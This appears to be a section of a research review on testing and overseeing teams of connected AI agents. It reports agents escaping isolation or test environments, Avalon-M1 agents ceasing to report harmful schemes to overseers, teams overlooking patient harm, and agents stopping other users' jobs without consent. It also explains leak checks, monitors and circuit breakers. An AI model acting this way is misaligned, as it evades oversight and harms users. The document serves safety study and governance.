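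A developer doesn't have to test every configuration if it can test the strongest one that someone could plausibly assemble. If that system fails at the dangerous task, weaker ones should fail too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already apply this idea to harnesses. OpenAI's framework calls for the "best presently-available scaffolds" (another word for harnesses), and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

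The strongest configuration isn't always the one with the most connections. Avalon-M1's teams did better on proofs with four hires than with eight, and the models in Li's experiments picked the wrong skill more often as their libraries grew. Testers therefore have to search for the best setup, perhaps by comparing many setups on harmless tasks that need similar skills and trying only the top few on the dangerous ones. Companies have sometimes skipped much simpler steps. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy history that some tests in the first year lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, although it thought the risk of seriously underestimating the models was low.

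A safety margin can cover part of what the search misses. With a margin, the company acts when a model comes close to a danger threshold, before it crosses. Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds", for example, are meant to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Based on the earlier conversion of the game results into time, a margin for teams of five would be about seven months of progress.

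That margin suits an average gain across many tasks, but the gain on a single task can be much larger. On the game FT09, a team of three scored about 80 percentage points higher than a single agent. On LP85 the single agents scored zero, so no percentage margin would have helped unless the company treated every zero as a warning. A margin based on partial progress would have worked better. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic found that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, but a jump from a new connection would break that assumption.

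Monitoring after release is the remaining defense. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, during which staff saw failures that the tests before deployment had missed. They paused access and used what they had learned to build new tests and safeguards before restoring limited access. These were failures of behavior rather than leaps in capability, but a company could find unexpected abilities in teams of instances the same way. It could also use monitoring to learn which team sizes, tools and memory stores customers combine, and add the common combinations to its next test.

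Monitoring works best for harms that start small. If the first sign of a new ability is a successful attack on a power grid, monitoring comes too late, so the most severe risks still need tests beforehand. Releasing a connection in stages helps combine monitoring with testing. A company that allows teams of four instances in the first month and eight in the second gets real data at each size and can stop before reaching 100.

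### Checking that isolated agents are isolated

Every comparison with separate agents assumes that they really are separate. Testers can't take this for granted after the July 2026 incident, when about 1,200 test agents that were supposed to be isolated made contact. If single agents secretly share results, the evaluator measures a team and records it as one agent. This makes the baseline look too strong, which can hide a real gain from connecting the agents.

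Testers can check for leaks by placing a different random string in each agent's files and searching the other agents' transcripts for it. A match proves that information passed between agents. Finding no match is weaker evidence that they were isolated, because an agent could pass on an idea without copying the string. Testers can also rerun part of the test one agent at a time, on machines wiped between runs, and see whether the success rate falls.

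The distribution of successes across batches is also informative. If agents succeed independently 10 percent of the time, batches of 20 should usually contain between zero and five successes. Several batches with none followed by one with 12 would suggest that a solution spread between agents, although a fault in that batch's test environment could produce the same pattern.

Shared services deserve particular attention because any system that two agents can write to is a possible message channel. After the incident, OpenAI reconfigured its research environment to remove potentially vulnerable shared services and tightened the separation between test machines and the internet. A check is useful only if a positive result stops the test. Constantin writes that in late May OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment and let the evaluation run.

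## Consequences for oversight and control

A company that knows what its connected agents can do still needs to know whether they will behave safely as a group. Developers mostly train and test models one at a time for honesty and refusal of harmful requests. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that such properties often don't carry over to groups, so a group can fail to accept correction from humans even when every member accepts it. In August 2026, Anderson found hardly any tests of groups in the system cards that developers publish with new models. Later experiments have begun to test groups.

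### Teams that miss what one agent would catch

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine on the same jobs. In one job, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to give up one goal or the other.

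In each team, a manager split the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agents' programs, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for the other two models.

A second job was to build a program that recommends news articles from a set in which the most popular tended to be misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, at three points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. An operator who had tested Mythos Preview teams only on the news job would have had no warning of the sepsis result.

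Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams generally did these things less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams' programs. Adjusting statistically for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to four points.

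The explanation is less certain than that figure suggests. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to quote evidence for them. On the news job, the same three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

Reviews by other coders, by dedicated reviewers or by the manager didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

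This combination brought the sepsis teams up to the single agents' level. On the news job, it brought the teams within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed eight points short. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead with authority over the team had a similar effect on Opus 4.1. All of these are Claude models, so teams built from other developers' models may respond differently.

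This problem seems to have come from dividing the work without making anyone responsible for the result. Cutting communication would not have solved it. The coders already could not message each other, and adding a group chat narrowed the sepsis gap for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

### Agents that work for different people

Srinivasan and colleagues' agents shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, each agent worked for a different user, and the users wanted more of a shared resource than was available. The study compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that served all the users. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings. For the computing budget and the software release, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently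 losing one.

| Setting | Coordinator | One agent per user | One agent per user, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64 | 30 | 7 |
| Changes merged before a software release | 92 | 81 | – |
| Urgent clinic appointments | 84 | 71 | 81 |

When agents shared a computing budget, isolating them was disastrous because they had no good way to agree on whose jobs mattered most. In the clinic, removing direct messages raised the score, but the agents could still read shared patient notes and a common calendar, which carried much of the information they needed. An administrator who wants to limit communication therefore has to know which channels the work depends on.

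In the fourth setting, personal assistants made a joint food order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94 percent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed it. But the request reached that agent's context in time in only 47 to 67 percent of those runs, depending on the model.

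The remedies that worked were different in each setting:

- **Computing budget:** The researchers added a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator, though the largest teams didn't.
- **Software release:** They told the agents the release manager's priorities and had a lead announce which change to drop. The score rose to 97 percent.
- **Clinic:** They told the agents to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the ordinary coordinator's 84.3.
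- **Joint orders:** They blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. This rescued 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs that had failed before, compared with 46 percent when the researchers simply ran them again. Letting only a lead check out rescued 47 percent, so it made almost no difference.

The most reliable remedy for the sepsis teams included a designated lead. Having a lead also helped with the computing budget, but it barely helped with joint orders, where the problem was unread messages. Companies can't assume a safeguard that worked for one group will work for another. The clinic result overstates the benefit of a team, because the coordinator didn't get the extra instructions.

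### Refusing to do harm without reporting it

Human overseers often rely on someone inside a group to tell them when something is wrong. Zarov and colleagues tested whether Avalon-M1, the model they trained to work in teams, would do this. They ran three simulated scenarios at ten points during training, with 30 runs at each point. In the first, agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, engineers came under pressure to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, some agents urged others to join a cyberattack.

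| Scenario | Refused to do harm | Reported it, early in training (step 50) | Reported it, end of training (step 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | All agents | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Cyberattack | All agents | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |

The rate at which agents flagged the doctored report fell to 36 percent partway through training and then recovered, and the difference between the first and last measurements could be due to chance. In the two other scenarios, reporting fell sharply and stayed low. The agents mostly still recognized the problem. Even at the end of training, agents in 70 percent of the cyberattack runs considered alerting the humans in charge of the test, but none did.

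Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. They also didn't train a comparable model to work alone, so the decline might have happened without any teamwork. They plan to try rewarding reports to outsiders.

The decline in reporting makes a lack of reports much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a group has a serious problem, and that agents never raise false alarms. If agents report 77 percent of real problems, hearing nothing lowers the chance of a problem to about 5 percent. If they report only 3 percent, hearing nothing leaves it at more than 19 percent. A company that tested only whether its agents refuse to do harm would have seen no change during training.

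### Approving and recording connections

Operators can also decide who may add a connection. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent register a role that determines which tools and data it can use. An agent that drafts invoices, for example, could read the price list but not send payments. The person who approves a link needs to consider the whole system. One manager might let an agent read customer records, and another might later let it send email. Each permission looks reasonable, but together they allow the agent to email private records to strangers.

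Few organizations seem to review whole systems in this way. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) examined reports that 31 organizations submitted under an international reporting framework for AI developers. Of the 26 that build or deploy agents, 20 described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessing the model together with its tools, memory, connected systems and surroundings. One of the 31, a tiny company, checks what each AI tool can reach and do without human action, so the practice doesn't require a large staff.

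These figures are organizations' own accounts of what they do, and they don't measure whether those practices prevent harm. The best evidence for having a single approver is indirect. The sepsis teams did better when one agent was responsible for the whole program. Approval also takes time, and ten agents can form 45 pairs, so approving every pair separately would soon become impractical. A company could instead approve whole classes of low-risk links in advance and individually review those that let agents spend money, change important systems or reach outsiders. Refusing all tools would make agents much worse at some tasks, such as the chart-reading test, where tools doubled Fable 5.1's score.

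Approval is of little use if nobody knows which connections exist. A useful record would list each connection, its owner, its purpose and the date it was added, and log what passes through it. Tomašev and colleagues propose logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, so that investigators can trace a harmful result back through a chain of agents. Investigators of the July 2026 incident had to reconstruct some messages and their times, which supports the case for such logs.

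Overseers can't tell from a list of permitted links how agents use those links. Zarov and colleagues cite a test from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in which 100 agents had only messaging tools and no assigned ranks. On formal proof-writing tasks, about a dozen agents came to lead smaller groups. The list of links would have been the same without these leaders, so overseers could have identified them only from the message log.

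Logs also contain far more text than people can read. Running each of the 74 scenarios in the benchmark from *Worse Together* once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. Agents process much of that text repeatedly, but even the new text would be too much for a person to check in full. Overseers will need software to pick out what matters, and that software can make mistakes. Detailed logs also contain users' private information, so operators have to limit who can read them and how long they keep them.

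### Limits on group size

Limiting group size keeps a system within the range its developer has tested and may also prevent some coordination failures. When *Worse Together* increased the number of agents sharing a computing budget from four to 16, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger groups had different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause. The result also concerns how well groups work rather than how dangerous they are, and there is little evidence that any particular size makes a group dangerous.

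How much a limit on team size lowers performance depends on where it is set. According to Zarov and colleagues, the Opus 5.5 system card reports that scores on 24-hour tasks kept rising as teams grew from one agent to 100, but with diminishing returns. Reducing a team from 100 agents to 50 might therefore lower scores only slightly, while reducing it from four to one could lower them a lot. For urgent work, the main effect of a limit is delay. With the same number of tokens, Avalon-M1's teams reached similar average scores across 12 benchmarks in about a third of the time a single agent needed.

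The limit also has to include every agent that a connection reaches. If ten teams of ten can't message each other but share one memory store, a discovery or mistake by any agent can reach the other 99, so the limit has to treat them as one group of 100.

### The origin and deletion of shared memories

Every entry in a shared memory store should have a record of which instance wrote it, when and on what evidence, and which later entries draw on it. Suppose an agent writes down a wrong rule about refunds. A program that condenses the store combines the rule with two correct entries, and two other agents base notes on the result. Deleting the original entry leaves the error in three places. If the links between entries are recorded, an administrator can find all three and check whether anything in them is worth keeping.

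Hu and colleagues' experiments with other users' preferences showed that labels alone don't ensure that agents use entries properly. Restricting which entries an agent can retrieve is safer than relying on it to interpret labels. Merged weights are harder to clean up because they have no separate entries to delete. In the merging experiments, narrow medical harm outlasted the general signs of misalignment.

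Accurate records can also cause trouble when every agent reads the same ones. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread their requests over two services or wait. Groups running on five different models left capacity unused even after all the agents had seen the same record of past successes. The loss was smaller when the agents in a group were also given different numbers than when they were all given the same number. With two of the models, agents chose each service about as often in one condition as in the other, so watching one agent at a time would have revealed almost no difference.

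Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging agents a fee for adding entries that mostly repeat what is already in the store, because repetition makes useful entries harder to find. They acknowledge that repetition is sometimes desirable. For example, two independent confirmations of a fact are stronger evidence than one, and a fee could discourage the second agent from recording its confirmation.

An operator that banned shared memory altogether would lose the gain of 2 to 12 points that shared pools brought in the memory experiments. It could keep much of that gain by sharing general procedures and leaving personal details in private memory.

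### Staged rollout and the power to disconnect

An operator can connect agents in stages, starting where mistakes do little damage. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents for higher-risk sectors may first need testing in a sealed environment, while those for lower-risk sectors may not. The results for Mythos Preview are a reason to separate stages by type of work as well as by group size, since a month of safe work on news recommendations does not show that a team of agents is ready to work in a hospital.

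Sealing off an environment limits both the harm and the good that agents can do. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem: agents are economically valuable because they affect the outside world, but every channel to that world could also let harm through. They recommend a partly open environment in which operators define, monitor and control every channel. Nobody has yet tried this on the scale they have in mind, so it is unknown how useful the agents would remain.

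Isolated agents can also miss results. In Anthropic's security experiment, coordinating agents and independent agents found largely different vulnerabilities, with only 12 in common. Part of the difference comes from the search plan, because the coordinating agents could choose where to look while the independent ones had assigned areas. Even so, a defender who ran only one kind of search would have missed many flaws.

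If a connection proves dangerous, someone must have the authority to cut it without a long discussion. Cybersecurity Dive reports that after the July 2026 incident, OpenAI promised to escalate faster and to pause certain activities when staff can't quickly resolve a security alert. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. A sudden surge in transactions between agents, for example, could trigger anything from slowing a few agents to pausing all nonessential activity. The operator also needs to keep track of tasks an agent has handed to others, because stopping that agent alone isn't enough.

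Disconnecting agents can itself cause harm. In the clinic runs without direct messages, GPT-5.6 Terra agents often stopped responding. The software retired them after five empty replies in a row, and nobody took over their callers. At least 63 of 1,045 urgent patients called back and reached no one, and none of them got an appointment by the deadline. Operators should plan who will take over agents' unfinished work when they are switched off, and practice the handover in advance.

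### Safeguards for networks with many owners

These measures are easiest to apply when one company runs all the agents. For networks that connect many companies' agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Rules of the network | Verified identities, limited roles, circuit breakers, deposits that an agent's owner loses if it does harm |
| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown, confinement to its own protected environment |
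| Monitoring | Tracking of risks across the network, independent human overseers, tests of groups as well as individuals |
| Law and institutions | Liability, common standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements |

Several layers of oversight can protect well if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If each of four layers independently misses 10 percent of dangerous events, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if a single weakness disables all four in 1 percent of cases, at least one in 100 gets through. Using the same AI model to run several layers would make such a shared weakness more likely.

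The plan includes human approval of important actions, but Tomašev and colleagues doubt that people could keep up. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages within 88 hours, or at least 30,000 an hour. At 30 seconds per message, reading them all would take about 250 people working without a break. Overseers would therefore have to concentrate on actions with real consequences, such as payments or changes to critical systems.

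Safety checks also cost money and slow agents down, so careful companies could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose a safety certificate that customers would pay extra for. This depends on inspectors being able to measure risk, which is difficult for complex tasks. The proposal as a whole has little direct evidence behind it, and they acknowledge that many of the measures are not yet fully developed in practice.

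Responsibility for harm is also unclear when agents belong to different owners. Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that the legal frameworks being developed for AI agents assume a single agent, although companies already combine agents from several providers. Suppose a traveler's agent uses a booking agent from one company and a payment agent from another. The booking agent repeats a payment request because the receipt is late, and the payment agent charges the traveler twice because both requests look valid. Both agents followed their own rules, and each company can blame the other.

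Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity without working out each employee's share of the blame. They would also tie every agent's identity to a legal owner, including agents that other agents create. But a group of agents that exists for only a few hours may lack the assets and registered address that a firm has. Deposits and compulsory insurance could at least ensure there is money for the victim while the owners dispute who was at fault.

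*Worse Together* describes a harder case, in which agents shared a computing budget. Those running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. The group as a whole usually did better in runs with this interference, but the affected users still lost out, and a rule based only on the group's total would not compensate them. The researchers also note that a team lead isn't always available when agents from different users meet by chance. People would have to agree in advance on who may overrule whom.

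Industry has begun to write rules of this kind. An industry pledge on AI agents, published in Wuzhen, China, on November 4, calls for reliable systems of trust, better interoperability, stronger security and protection of users' rights, according to DoNews' *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026). The pledge isn't binding. The article proposes judging its success by whether users know what they have authorized, whether companies keep records of what agents do together, and whether someone can find and stop a task that goes wrong.
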